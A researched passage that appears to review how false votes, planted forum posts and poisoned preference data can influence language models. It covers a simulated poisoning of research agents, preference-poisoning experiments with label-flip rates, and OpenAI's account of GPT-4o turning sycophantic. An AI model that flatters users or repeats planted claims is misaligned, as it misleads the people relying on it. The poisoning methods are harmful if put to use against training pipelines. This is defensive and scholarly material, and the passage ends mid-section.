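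On a forum, a false upvote can attract genuine ones in two ways. A reader may think better of a comment because it already has points. If the site sorts comments by score, the vote also moves the comment up the page, where more people see it and some of them upvote it regardless of its score. In both cases, real people cast the extra votes from their own accounts. A site that later deletes the false votes has no reason to delete the extra ones, and it can't tell them apart from votes people would have cast anyway.

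Researchers can't tell from ordinary voting records how much an early vote changes a comment's final score, because a comment that does well early may simply be good. They can measure the effect by picking comments at random and giving each one a vote. The chosen comments are then as good, on average, as the ones left alone, so a reliable difference in final scores must come from the planted votes.

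### One vote on a news site

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor ran the best-known experiment of this kind, described in *Social influence bias* (2013). It covered 101,281 comments over five months on a news site that worked much like Reddit. MIT News reported that the researchers could not name the site for legal reasons. They gave some comments an upvote and others a downvote, and left the rest alone for comparison.

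A planted upvote made the next reader 32% more likely to upvote the comment. This increase is relative, so if 50 in every 1,000 readers would normally have upvoted, 66 would do so after the planted vote. The effect accumulated as more readers arrived, and final ratings were 25% higher on average.

Readers on this site added to planted upvotes, but planted downvotes had no comparable effect. Readers who saw an undeserved low score tended to correct it with upvotes, and the final ratings of the downvoted comments did not differ significantly from those of untouched comments.

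The site listed comments by how recent they were, so a planted vote did not move a comment up the page, and the herding must have come mainly from seeing the score. Muchnik and colleagues traced it to a mixture of readers changing their opinion and readers voting who otherwise would not have, on a site where people already tended to upvote. The herding also varied with the topic and with whether the reader counted the commenter as a friend or an enemy. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, a post on his website, describes the result as path dependence, meaning that a final rating depends partly on which votes came first.

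### False popularity in a music market

A planted vote is a small intervention, so two earlier experiments, run on a purpose-built website called Music Lab, give a better idea of how far popularity can drift from what people would choose on their own.

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and let them hear, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. A fifth of the participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers divided the others among eight separate "worlds", in which people could also see how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. They planted no votes and started every count at zero, so the worlds could differ only through chance and the herding that followed.

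A song could do well in one world and poorly in another, and in all eight worlds downloads were more concentrated on a few hits than among the people who chose independently. Both effects grew when the site listed the songs in order of popularity instead of arranging them randomly in a grid. Salganik and colleagues used a song's popularity among the independent choosers as a measure of its quality. By that measure, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could have almost any result. A developer who downloads a forum's scores in effect has data from a single world, with no independent group for comparison.

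In the second experiment, Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, let download counts build up without interference and then inverted them for some of the 12,207 participants, so that the most popular song appeared to be the least popular and the second appeared to be second from last. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, because later participants downloaded the songs that seemed to be doing well, but the very best songs recovered in the long run. The inversion also weakened the link between a song's appeal and its popularity, and people downloaded fewer songs overall, perhaps because they sampled the apparent hits and disliked them.

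Why would only the best songs recover? In *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, van de Rijt describes a process in which many people follow the leader but enough others choose what is best, and their choices give later arrivals a reason to do the same. A simplified contest between two songs illustrates the first step. Suppose a share $s$ of newcomers download whichever song is ahead, while the others choose for themselves and a share $q$ of them prefer the better song. If the better song has fallen behind, it receives a share $(1-s)q$ of new downloads, and it will eventually retake the lead if

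$$(1-s)\,q > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

If 30% of newcomers download whichever song is leading, a trailing song that 80% of the other newcomers prefer gets 56% of new downloads and catches up. A trailing song that only 60% of them prefer gets 42% and stays behind, however many people arrive. These percentages are invented, but they suggest that later downloads are least likely to correct a false lead in close contests, which also take the fewest false votes to reverse.

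Recovery can be quicker when people know the products. In *Culling the Herd*, Godinho de Matos and colleagues (2016) worked with a telecommunications company that rented films to customers. They artificially promoted some films and demoted others in a list ordered by customers' ratings. The false positions influenced customers at first, but later ratings returned the films to roughly their true places fairly quickly. The researchers tentatively suggest that many customers already knew something about the films from elsewhere, unlike the teenagers who rated unknown bands. Forum comments probably vary in the same way, since thousands of people can judge a comment about a famous film, but most readers of a comment about an obscure tax rule have little to go on except its score.

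### Posts and comments on Reddit

*Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) reports the largest experiments with planted votes, which ran on Reddit between September 2013 and January 2014. Every two minutes, a program picked the newest post and randomly gave it an upvote, a downvote or no vote. The vote arrived after a random delay of up to an hour, and the program recorded the post's score four days later. A second program did the same for new comments under posts that were gaining attention. The researchers checked periodically that Reddit had not blocked their accounts or begun to ignore their votes.

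| | Posts | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the experiment | 93,019 | 96,486 |
| Average final score after one upvote | 11.02% higher | No significant change |
| Average final score after one downvote | 5.15% lower | 37.4% lower |
| Chance of a very high score after one upvote | 24.6% higher | Little change |
| Chance of a very high score after one downvote | Little change | 46.6% lower |

(The paper's introduction gives the number of comments as 128,316, but its breakdown by group adds up to 96,486. For posts, a very high score means at least 2,000.)

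The results for comments are almost the reverse of those from the unnamed news site, where upvotes had a lasting effect and downvotes did not. Glenski and Weninger suggest that the difference comes from how the two sites order comments. Reddit sorted them by votes and showed only the top 200 by default, so in a long thread a single downvote could hide a new comment from readers who might have voted it back up. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers could not test it because they did not record each comment's position on the page. For posts, they attribute most of the gain from an upvote to greater visibility.

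Timing also mattered more for comments. An upvote on a post had about the same effect whether it came immediately or an hour later, while an upvote on a comment had no detectable effect if it was delayed by an hour.

At least half of the Reddit posts ended with a score of 2 or less, while a few reached the thousands and pulled up the averages. Glenski and Weninger therefore also used statistical tests that depend less on extreme scores. These tests confirmed both effects on posts and also showed a difference between upvoted and untouched comments. Upvotes on comments may therefore have had an effect that was too small or irregular to move the average reliably.

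The effects also varied across subreddits. Among the 500 with the most posts, upvotes had a statistically significant effect in 22% and downvotes in 21.6%, though some of the others may have had too few posts for the effect to show. Weninger, Johnston and Glenski had already described the experiment on posts in *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015), so the two papers do not independently confirm each other.

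### What remains after the false votes are gone

Glenski and Weninger subtracted their own vote from every score before comparing the groups. The 11% gain for upvoted posts would therefore have remained if Reddit had deleted every planted vote after four days.

Collins reports in *The Impressive Power of an Upvote on Reddit* that posts given one planted upvote averaged just over 32 points. If this was 11% more than untouched posts received, the untouched posts averaged about 29 points, and the planted vote brought in roughly 3.2 further points from genuine voters.

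Suppose two posts would have ended with scores of 60 and 40 without interference. If there is no herding, a group needs 21 planted votes to put the second post ahead. If each planted vote also attracts 3.2 genuine points, five are enough, because they add 5 points directly and 16 through herding, which brings the second post to 61. When the site deletes the five planted votes, the second post falls to 56 and the first post leads again, but by 4 points instead of 20.

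With seven planted votes, deleting them no longer restores the original order. Herding adds about 22 points, so the second post would still have about 62 after the site removed every false vote. In general, if $m$ planted votes each attract $h$ genuine points, they reverse a lead of $L$ when $m(1+h) > L$, and the reversal remains after deletion when $mh > L$.

The experiment is not enough evidence to treat these figures as a forecast. Each post received only one planted vote, and additional planted votes might each attract fewer genuine votes than the first. The average of 3.2 also comes largely from a few posts that became very popular, while most attracted few votes of any kind. Finally, the example concerns posts, but developers usually build preference pairs from comments, and the Reddit experiment found no reliable average gain from upvoting comments.

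Planted votes on posts matter where developers filter by score. GPT-2's WebText collection had a threshold of 3 karma, and at least half of the posts in this experiment ended at 2 or lower. A single planted vote could have lifted a post from 2 to 3 without any herding. In that case, deleting the vote before anyone collected the data would have completely undone the damage.

How quickly a site deletes false votes presumably matters for herding too, since a vote that disappears within minutes has little time to influence anyone. Glenski and Weninger never withdrew a planted vote partway through, so their results don't show how quickly a site would have to act.

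### From single votes to campaigns

Random assignment makes these experiments good evidence that early votes cause later ones. They are weaker evidence about organised manipulation, because the researchers scattered single votes over items they had not chosen for any purpose, whereas a real group would concentrate its votes on items it cared about. Glenski and Weninger expect several artificial votes to produce more herding than one, which seems likely, but a sudden burst might also make readers suspicious or alert moderators. Carman, Koerber and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Visibility of Political and Apolitical Threads on Reddit via Score Boosting*, studied a case closer to a campaign, in which somebody deliberately raises a thread's score to make it more visible. Genuine voters may still dislike a thread after it becomes more visible.

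More recent experiments have mostly tested other signals. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026) describes a large field experiment on Facebook that placed comments under advertisements before users saw them. Adding comments of any kind raised later engagement by 13%, or 0.065 percentage points, which implies that only about one user in 200 engaged without them. Comments opposing the advertisement attracted more interactions and clicks than supportive ones. A system that treats engagement as a sign of approval could therefore rate a post more highly because of comments opposing it.

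*The Ranking Effect* (2025) is closer to the Reddit experiments. Its 585 participants viewed screenshots of r/popular, a feed of trending Reddit posts, that had been altered to change the order of the posts and to show or hide their votes and comment counts. This design can separate the influence of a post's position from that of its score, which the 2013 experiment could not do. But participants' choices did not affect what later participants saw, so the study could not measure how herding builds up.

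Reddit has changed since Glenski and Weninger planted their votes. In 2014 it stopped showing separate upvote and downvote totals, and it now removes many votes that it considers inauthentic. *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025), an audit of r/popular, describes a ranking that probably combines a post's score, its age, the rate of new comments, and some measures of the quality of the post and its discussion. One early vote may affect such a ranking less than it did in 2013, although fake comments might affect it more.

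None of these researchers trained a model on the scores they had altered, and a change in scores does not always change the labels. If the lower-scored comment gained 11%, a pair with scores of 10 and 14 would keep its order, but a pair with scores of 20 and 21 would reverse. The number of labels herding can corrupt therefore depends on how many close pairs a dataset contains and whether the induced votes go to the lower-scored comment.

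## What has been observed on working platforms and in deployed models

For false votes to affect a deployed model, someone must cast them, the website must miss them or remove them too late, a developer must train on the affected scores, and the training must change how the model answers. There is plenty of evidence of the first stage on Reddit and GitHub. As for the last, OpenAI has described how a ChatGPT model became more flattering after training that drew on users' thumbs-up clicks. The stages in between are much harder to observe because they happen inside companies.

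### Campaigns on Reddit aimed at chatbots

In June 2026, the moderators of r/biohackers, a subreddit about supplements and experimental drugs, announced a ban on new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. Peptides are short chains of amino acids, which some companies sell for uses that regulators haven't approved. 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reported that the moderators believed these companies had been covertly filling the forum with posts for chatbots to pick up. Marketers call this AI-engine optimisation or generative engine optimisation, after search-engine optimisation, the older practice of getting pages to rank highly on Google. The ban also stopped honest members from starting threads on two of the forum's most popular subjects.

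A moderator later described a typical case to 404 Media, which included it in *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*. Somebody posted screenshots from an app that tracks peptide doses and asked for advice about their cholesterol. Once the thread had attracted comments, the poster added a link to the app, supposedly because people kept asking about it. The moderator, who eventually deleted the thread, believes that the app's makers wrote the post and used bots for some of the comments. Moderators told TechSpot of a similar pattern in which a broad question about a supplement draws many genuine opinions, and brand names then appear among the replies.

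All of this depends on the moderators' judgement. They know their forums well, but they can't see who paid for a post, and an enthusiastic customer can sound a lot like a salesman. Some evidence also comes from sellers. Kumari's *Why AI-generated spam is becoming a bigger threat to online communities* reports that the founder of one marketing agency told Bloomberg that ChatGPT had cited some of her posts within a day of publication, and acknowledged that Reddit had removed some of them.

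These reports mostly concern planted text and don't include its vote counts. If a developer builds preference pairs from scores, a planted comment that nobody upvotes will rarely become the preferred response. Such a comment would matter more to a method like DGRO, which learns from whatever a community accepts. A promotional comment that survives moderation would be a false acceptance signal even without upvotes, and a chain of bot replies would add to comment depth, one of the measures Gerard and Volkova used for Reddit.

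### What Reddit's enforcement figures count

Reddit itself has provided better evidence about votes. On 6 July 2026, the company announced that its automated systems were revoking nearly 2 million inauthentic votes a day, according to Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI*. They were also catching about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day and blocking 23 million views of spam. PPC Land reported that Steve Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, had given the same figure for votes in an earlier post.

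Five extra votes were enough to reverse the thread about the burnt pan. At that rate, two million votes could reverse 400,000 such threads, more than the number of pairs in the original SHP dataset. This comparison only gives a sense of scale, because Reddit revoked the two million votes counted here and real campaigns surely put many votes on the same few items.

Reddit's own figures count only the votes its systems caught. The published total would be the same if Reddit caught 95% of false votes and missed about 105,000 a day, or if it caught half and missed about 2 million a day. The total also includes any honest votes that Reddit revoked by mistake, and it doesn't separate coordinated groups from lone bots.

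The time Reddit takes to revoke a false vote also matters, because the vote can cause herding and developers may copy the thread in the meantime. Engadget reported that Reddit now acts within five seconds of detecting a problem, but that figure seems to concern harmful content, and it excludes the time before detection. A vote could influence readers for days before the system flags it.

Reddit claimed that users' exposure to spam fell by 20% in the first quarter of 2026, but press accounts differ on the period used for comparison. Engadget gives it as the previous three months. The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026) gives it as the same quarter a year earlier, as do Social Media Today and Kumari, who puts "year-on-year" in quotation marks. The yearly comparison is therefore more likely to be right. Either way, the figure measures how much spam people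 saw, so a developer can't use it to work out how many false votes remained in the scores.

The figures also don't establish that manipulation is growing. Social Media Today took the 23 million blocked views as a sign of a significant increase in inauthentic activity, whereas The Star reported that Reddit attributed the rise in detected spam mainly to better tools. A company has some reason to prefer the second explanation, but detection counts can't show which is correct, because they rise both when spam increases and when the tools improve.

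Automated systems do only part of the moderation. Kumari reports that community moderators made more than 52% of all removals of posts and comments in the second half of 2025. Volunteers therefore provide much of the protection for a signal that large companies pay to license.

### Suspected fake stars on GitHub

False approval is much easier to observe on GitHub, where programmers share code, because the site publishes who starred what and when. Users star a repository (a project's collection of files) to show appreciation or to bookmark it. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) searched the public record of 326 million stars from July 2019 to December 2024 for two patterns.

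The first pattern is an account that stars one repository and then does almost nothing else. Many honest people also sign up, star something and never return, so the researchers counted these accounts only where at least 50 of them had starred the same repository. The second pattern is a group of accounts that star the same repositories at about the same time. The researchers' program looked for at least 50 accounts and 10 repositories such that each repository had received stars from at least half of the accounts within some 30-day period. Honest users who like the same ten projects would rarely find them all in the same few weeks.

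The search flagged about 6 million stars, a little under 2% of all stars in the period. Of these, 4.93 million came from the lockstep pattern. Some went to well-known projects that probably never asked for them, perhaps because the accounts were trying to look normal. To filter out such projects, He and colleagues kept a repository only if suspected stars made up more than 10% of its total and if, in at least one month, it received more than 50 of them and they made up more than half of that month's stars. This left 18,617 repositories, 301,000 accounts and 3.81 million stars in what they call fake star campaigns. The 3.81 million figure is the better one to use for deliberate promotion.

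He and colleagues tested how much the program misses by running it on a malware campaign that other investigators had already exposed. It found 688 of the campaign's 847 repositories (81%) and 76% of its accounts. False positives are harder to measure because nobody has a list of which stars are genuine, so they checked how many of the flagged repositories and accounts had since disappeared from GitHub.

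| Share deleted by January 2025 | Random comparison sample | Everything flagged | Suspected campaigns only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repositories | 5.03% | 70.05% | 90.42% |
| Accounts | 3.54% | 18.77% | 57.07% |

The gap is far too large to be chance, but it is indirect evidence. GitHub may have deleted many of the repositories for spreading malware, regardless of their stars. The 43% of campaign accounts that remained could be innocent or well-disguised fakes. He et al. say that their evidence isn't enough to justify punishing anyone. That would require private records such as IP addresses.

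Campaigns became much more common in 2024. The researchers linked a campaign to about one in six of the repositories that gained at least 50 stars in July 2024. Judging by their names, most of the deleted repositories posed as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, and were probably bait for malware. Those that remained included many AI-related projects. Only 78 of the 18,617 repositories reached GitHub's list of trending projects, so the false stars seem to have had little effect on the platform's own ranking.

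He and colleagues also estimated whether fake stars attract genuine ones, the same herding effect that the Reddit experiments tested. In their statistical model, doubling the number of fake stars a repository gains in a month is associated with roughly 5% more genuine stars the next month, compared with about 29% more for doubling the genuine stars. After two months, repositories with more fake stars in their past gain slightly fewer genuine ones. This is weaker evidence than a field experiment because the fake stars were not assigned at random. For example, a careless maintainer might both buy stars and neglect the project, and the neglect could explain the later decline.

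### Whether stars select training code

Developers have used stars to choose code for training language models. *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code* (2022) presents PolyCoder, a model trained on code from repositories with at least 50 stars. He and colleagues also chose 50 stars as their cut-off for suspicion, because sellers often deal in batches of at least 50. One small purchase could therefore have qualified an unknown repository for PolyCoder's training data. However, PolyCoder's developers collected their code in October 2021, before campaigns began to gain momentum in 2022, so fewer campaigns could have affected it.

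Later developers relied on stars less heavily. *SantaCoder: don't reach for the stars!* (2023) tested a minimum of five stars and advised against it. That threshold would discard a lot of data, since more than 40% of the files had no stars. *Dolma* (2024), an open collection of text and code for training language models, still removed code from repositories with few or no stars, as one of several rules that together improved results. *Seed-Coder* (2025) used a language model to grade samples of code from 0 to 10. The grades depended only on the code, so extra stars couldn't raise them. A smaller model was then trained to imitate the grades, and roughly the worst tenth of all files were dropped.

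Where stars affect training, they only determine which files a model imitates, as the karma threshold did for GPT-2's training text. A campaign would also have to keep its repository online until a model developer copied it, and 84% of the suspected repositories were active for less than ten days. Hao He and colleagues did not check how many of them ended up in training data, but a program could do so fairly easily for an open collection like Dolma by comparing the two lists of repositories.

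### Planted text in chatbot answers

The campaigns on Reddit aim mainly at retrieval. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026), a study from Cornell Tech, measures how well this can work against agents that answer a question by running many web searches and writing a report with citations. When the researchers put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open systems, the searches kept returning the same few pages, so they would dilute a single false comment less than one might expect. Between 17% and 23% of the retrieved links led to sites where the public can post, and more than half of those led to Reddit.

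They then simulated an attack without posting anything online. Their software intercepted the agent's search results and, in the excerpt from one frequently retrieved page, inserted about 13 words recommending something fictitious. In one example, the agent then recommended a nonexistent Mexican restaurant near Austin and cited the Reddit thread as its source.

| System | Runs in which the altered page came up | Reports naming the invented item, out of all runs | Reports naming it, when the page came up |
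|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

The paper's abstract gives the last column's range, 38% to 51%, but omits the condition. Overall, the planted sentence reached between a fifth and just over a third of the reports. When Zhang and colleagues instead added a longer passage to the end of complete Reddit threads, the invented item appeared in 18% to 31% of all reports, although the passage made up less than 4% of the text the agents retrieved.

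The manipulation worked less well on some topics. An invented cryptocurrency appeared in at most 30% of reports when the page was retrieved, and in none of those from STORM. Zhang and colleagues guess that the language model is less likely to accept such claims. After a draft of their paper drew publicity, they also tested 460 supplement questions adapted from Reddit. In 10% of its reports, the agent recommended a compound that doesn't exist. It retrieved the altered text for only about a fifth of these questions, which were more varied than the earlier ones.

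It is uncertain how much of this applies to commercial chatbots. All three agents wrote their reports with GPT-4o-mini, a small model that was already old when the paper appeared. The researchers considered it unethical to plant falsehoods on the live web, so they didn't attack any commercial system and only looked at what such systems cite. Google's Gemini Deep Research drew 12.1% of its citations from sites where anybody can post. OpenAI's equivalent drew 0.4%, or three citations in 176 reports, so an attacker would have few ways to influence it unless it also uses pages it doesn't cite. The simulation also assumed that the planted text stays up long enough for a search engine to index it, but moderators do remove some such text, as they did on r/biohackers.

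Blocking every site with public posts stopped the attack completely and lowered an automated score of the reports' quality only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The researchers warn, however, that this score is a poor measure of what readers lose when an agent ignores people's first-hand experience. Filters that looked for odd wording did badly because the planted text read more smoothly than most genuine comments.

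In these simulations, Zhang and colleagues put their text at the end of each page, the worst position for an attacker, and note that upvotes from bots could move it towards the top. This is probably the most direct way for false votes to affect a chatbot's answers, but the simulations included no votes, so they don't show how large the effect would be.

None of the agents learned anything from the planted text either. An agent that had learned to prefer the invented restaurant would have recommended it at least sometimes when the altered page didn't come up, but the restaurant never appeared in those reports.

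The retrieval route can change quickly, as it did in August 2026. Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* reported figures from Promptwatch, a company that tracks which sources chatbots cite. Reddit accounted for 3.83% of the citations in ChatGPT's searches between 18 July and 7 August. Its share had dropped below 1% by 14 August and averaged 0.52% over the next few days. Reddit citations fell less sharply in Google's AI Overviews (11%) and AI Mode (31%).

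Promptwatch suspects that ChatGPT changed how it selects sources, but warns that a fault in its data collection could have caused the apparent drop. If the drop is real, companies that had spent months planting comments on Reddit lost most of their audience on ChatGPT within about a week, without any change to what people posted or how they voted.

### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas, behavior that AI researchers call sycophancy. This is the best-documented case of users' approval changing a deployed model, and it involved no coordinated campaign. OpenAI explained what had happened in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* on 29 April and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May.

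In the first post, OpenAI said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. In the second, it said it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the signals it already used in training. It believed that the update's changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the problem.

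An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the main signal, while the flattering answer scores 0.8 points higher on the signal from users' clicks. If the developer adds the two signals with equal weight, the frank answer wins by 0.2. If the clicks count one and a half times as much, the flattering answer gains 1.2 points from them and wins by 0.2, so the model's behaviour can reverse without any change in users' opinions.

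OpenAI did not publish the weights it used, and the update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and added fresher data. In the company's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial alone, but the combination may have caused the flattery. Nobody outside OpenAI can therefore say how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up signal, and the company's own explanation was tentative.

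OpenAI's standard evaluations before release looked good, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its manner was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. The trial was very unlikely to reveal the problem because it relied on user approval, which had helped cause the problem.

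OpenAI had completed the release by Friday 25 April. On Sunday night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about a day. The company could undo the training so quickly because it had kept the old weights and people had noticed the fault within days. If people discover a bias only after several further rounds of training, restoring the old weights also discards everything the model has learned since.

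Many of the users who clicked presumably enjoyed a compliment, and this shared taste pushed their clicks in one direction, much as coordinated votes do, although the users were not following a plan. The episode is good evidence that approval clicks can help change how a deployed model behaves. It is much weaker evidence that a group could do the same on purpose, since the group would have to outweigh honest clicks from an enormous number of users on whatever subject it cared about. OpenAI doesn't explain in its posts how it screens those clicks for fake accounts.

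### Whether anyone has attacked a deployed model's training this way

In none of these cases has anyone confirmed that coordinated votes changed the trained preferences of a deployed model. To confirm this, an investigator would have to show that a group altered particular scores, that a developer trained on the altered scores, and that the model would have behaved differently without them. The platform holds the voting records, while the developer holds the training data and is the only one able to retrain the model without the suspect votes. Outsiders can sometimes show that a group altered scores, as He and colleagues did for GitHub, but they can't establish much more unless the developer publishes its data.

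The usual motive for the campaigns on Reddit, marketing, also gives little reason to target training. A marketer who plants a comment can ask ChatGPT about the product the next day to check whether it worked. An effect on trained preferences might take months to appear, if it appeared at all, and the marketer would have no good way to distinguish it from the new model's other changes. Probably few companies would pay for that. But the campaigns' false votes and comments remain on the site unless somebody removes them, and a model later trained on the same threads will learn from them whether or not anyone intended it.

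Nobody has come forward with a case, but this is only weak evidence that none has occurred. Millions of people could see GPT-4o's flattery, and their complaints forced OpenAI to investigate. A slight preference for one brand of supplement would appear only in answers about supplements, and most people who received them would have no reason to find them odd.

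## Experiments that train language models on false feedback

To study the effect of false votes, researchers falsify part of a preference dataset, train one model on it and another on the clean version, and compare how the two behave. They use open models, whose weights anyone can download, because outsiders can't remove suspect votes from a commercial model's training data and retrain it.

How much these experiments reveal about organised voting depends on what the attacker controls. Forum voters control only which of two comments is labelled better, because other people wrote the comments. Chatbot users who rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down also control the prompts, but the model writes the answers. A contractor who supplies a dataset controls whole preference pairs, including the text of both responses. Most published attacks assume more power than a group of voters has. Often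 this is extra information, such as a copy of the complete dataset or a model already trained on it.

### Attackers with only prompts and votes

In *LLM Hypnosis*, an MIT study, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker with roughly the access of an ordinary user, who can prompt a chatbot and approve or disapprove of its answers. The attacker has to get the model to produce a false sentence first, because the attacker can't give one directly to the developer. The researchers used prompts that led the model to answer sometimes falsely and sometimes truthfully, and the attacker approved only the false answers. The mixture matters because feedback can only strengthen an answer that the model sometimes gives, and has little effect on one that it always gives. The researchers tried only the prompting step on GPT-5, which gave the false answer 43% of the time.

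The experiments mainly used Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and trained it with KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation). KTO is related to DPO but learns from single answers marked good or bad instead of pairs of answers, so it is better suited to thumbs-up clicks. In the basic experiment, 200 of the 2,000 training examples came from the attacker. The other 1,800 came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset that represented feedback from honest users.

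One of the false claims was that an invented animal exists. Before the attack, the model chose this claim in 5% of questions that offered a true and a false option. Afterwards it did so in 51%, or 65% if the attacker's prompts had also included the question the attacker was targeting. Its score on a short test of general knowledge stayed at around 60%, so a developer who ran only such tests would not have noticed the change.

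| False content and training method | Poisoned examples | False option chosen | False open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animals, KTO | 200 of 2,000 | 51% or 65% | Almost none |
| Invented animals, KTO | 5,000 of 10,000 | – | 16% |
| Invented animals, DPO | 200 of 2,000 | 11% | 5% |
| Financial news, KTO | 200 of 2,000 | 80.7% | Almost none |
| Financial news, KTO | 100 added to 10,000 clean | 73% | – |
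| Insecure code, KTO | 200 of 2,000 | 53% | 60% |

The figures for financial news, which look the most alarming, start from a higher baseline. Even without poisoning, the model chose the false headlines 34% of the time, probably because small models often guess at such questions.

The last column is closer to how people use chatbots, since people rarely give a chatbot two answers to choose from. When Hillel and colleagues asked the model directly about the invented animals or the financial news, it went back to its original answers. This happened with training sets of 1,000 to 5,000 examples, of which 10% to 40% were poisoned. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, where the attacker supplied half the feedback, the model gave false answers 16% of the time.

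Insecure code was the exception. The attacker favoured code that leaves out a security check, and the model then left it out of 60% of its solutions to open-ended tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening a habit a model has already learned is easier than making it contradict facts it has learned. If that is right, votes that favour one real brand over another might have more effect than votes for an invented fact, though the researchers didn't test brands.

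The results for DPO were much weaker. The paper is unclear about whether 11% is the final rate or the increase over the original model, but either is far below the 51% or more that KTO produced. This gap suggests that the vulnerability depends heavily on the training method, although Hillel and colleagues call the effects "comparable" and conclude that it doesn't. They kept the settings for the two methods as similar as they could, and DPO might have had a larger effect with settings chosen for it.

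When the researchers instead let the attacker write the answers, the model chose the false claim about the animals in 97% of two-option questions and stated it in 93% of open-ended ones. Control over the text therefore greatly increased the attack's effect on the two-option questions and accounted for nearly all of its effect on the open-ended ones.

In these experiments, software rather than people generated the prompts and labels, and all of the attacker's votes entered the training data. One person could probably cast 200 votes in an afternoon, but a company that trains on user votes, as OpenAI did for GPT-4o, might limit how many it accepts from one account or use only a small sample.

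### Random and targeted label flips

The vote arithmetic suggests that careless errors should do much less damage than coordinated ones. Experiments on reward models support this and also show that the damage depends heavily on which labels the attacker reverses.

An early example is *RLHFPoison* (2023), which reversed labels so that the reward model would give longer answers higher scores. To limit the damage to quality, it reversed only the labels of pairs whose two responses got similar scores from a clean reward model. On a forum, those are probably also the pairs that a few votes could reverse.

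In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared random and targeted label flips. They took about 102,000 preference pairs chosen to teach safe behaviour, reversed between 0.5% and 5% of the labels, and trained new reward models. They selected the pairs to reverse at random, by how far apart a clean reward model scored the two responses, or by their own method, which uses a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that breaks down the reward model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. They identified 32 features related to safety and reversed the pairs in which those features most clearly favoured the safe response.

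The table gives safety scores on RewardBench for their model with 1 billion parameters, which scored 92.30 when they trained it on clean labels.

| Labels reversed | Random pairs | Pairs with the largest score gap | Pairs chosen by safety features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 93.24 | 89.86 | 83.11 |
| 1% | 91.89 | 86.08 | 79.73 |
| 2.5% | 92.03 | 82.03 | 78.11 |
| 5% | 92.84 | 77.70 | 71.76 |

Reversing 5% of the labels at random, or about 5,100 pairs, made no real difference to safety, but reversing about 510 well-chosen pairs lowered the safety score by nine points. The targeted attack was also hard to notice. With 5% of labels reversed, the model scored 91.34 for ordinary chat, slightly higher than the clean model's 89.39. Choosing pairs by the score gap lowered the chat score to 57.54, which any developer would have spotted.

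A group of voters couldn't choose pairs this way, because they would need the developer's dataset and a reward model trained on it. Developers have both, and Shi and colleagues found that removing the 4% of pairs with the lowest safety ranking raised the safety score from 92.30 to 94.20. They trained only reward models, so their results don't show how much the damage would affect a language model.

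Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, tested how reversed preference labels affect a reward model and the language model trained with it. Their attacker can change only labels and wants to promote one response. For the hardest test, they chose the response scored lowest by a reward model trained on unaltered labels, then reversed labels on pairs containing similar responses. With LLaMA-7B and a dataset of about 30,000 pairs, reversing 0.3% of the labels, or roughly 90, was enough for complete success in getting the reward model to rank the response above others. They then ran RLHF with 1% to 5% of labels reversed, this time promoting a response picked at random. The language model chose it in 93% to 99% of cases, compared with less than 1% before the attack. These RLHF figures come from a single run, because training was expensive.

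If each reversal took five votes, as it would for the thread about the burnt pan, 90 reversals would take 450 votes, which many groups could manage. But the dataset was unusually easy to attack because it contained many copies of a limited set of prompts and responses, so a few labels could determine whether one response was preferred. Forum threads contain less repetition. When Junlin Wu and colleagues built pairs from Amazon reviews, reversing 1% of the labels gave a success rate of 60% to 70%. In two simulated-robot tasks, reversing even 10% succeeded only slightly more than half the time. The attacker also had to see the data to choose which labels to reverse. Voters can read forum threads, which are public, but they can't know which ones a developer will use or how the developer will turn them into pairs.

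### The figure of 0.5% for DPO

*Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) reports that an attacker can make a model harmful by poisoning only 0.5% of its preference pairs. The 0.5% figure is for an attacker with more power than voters have.

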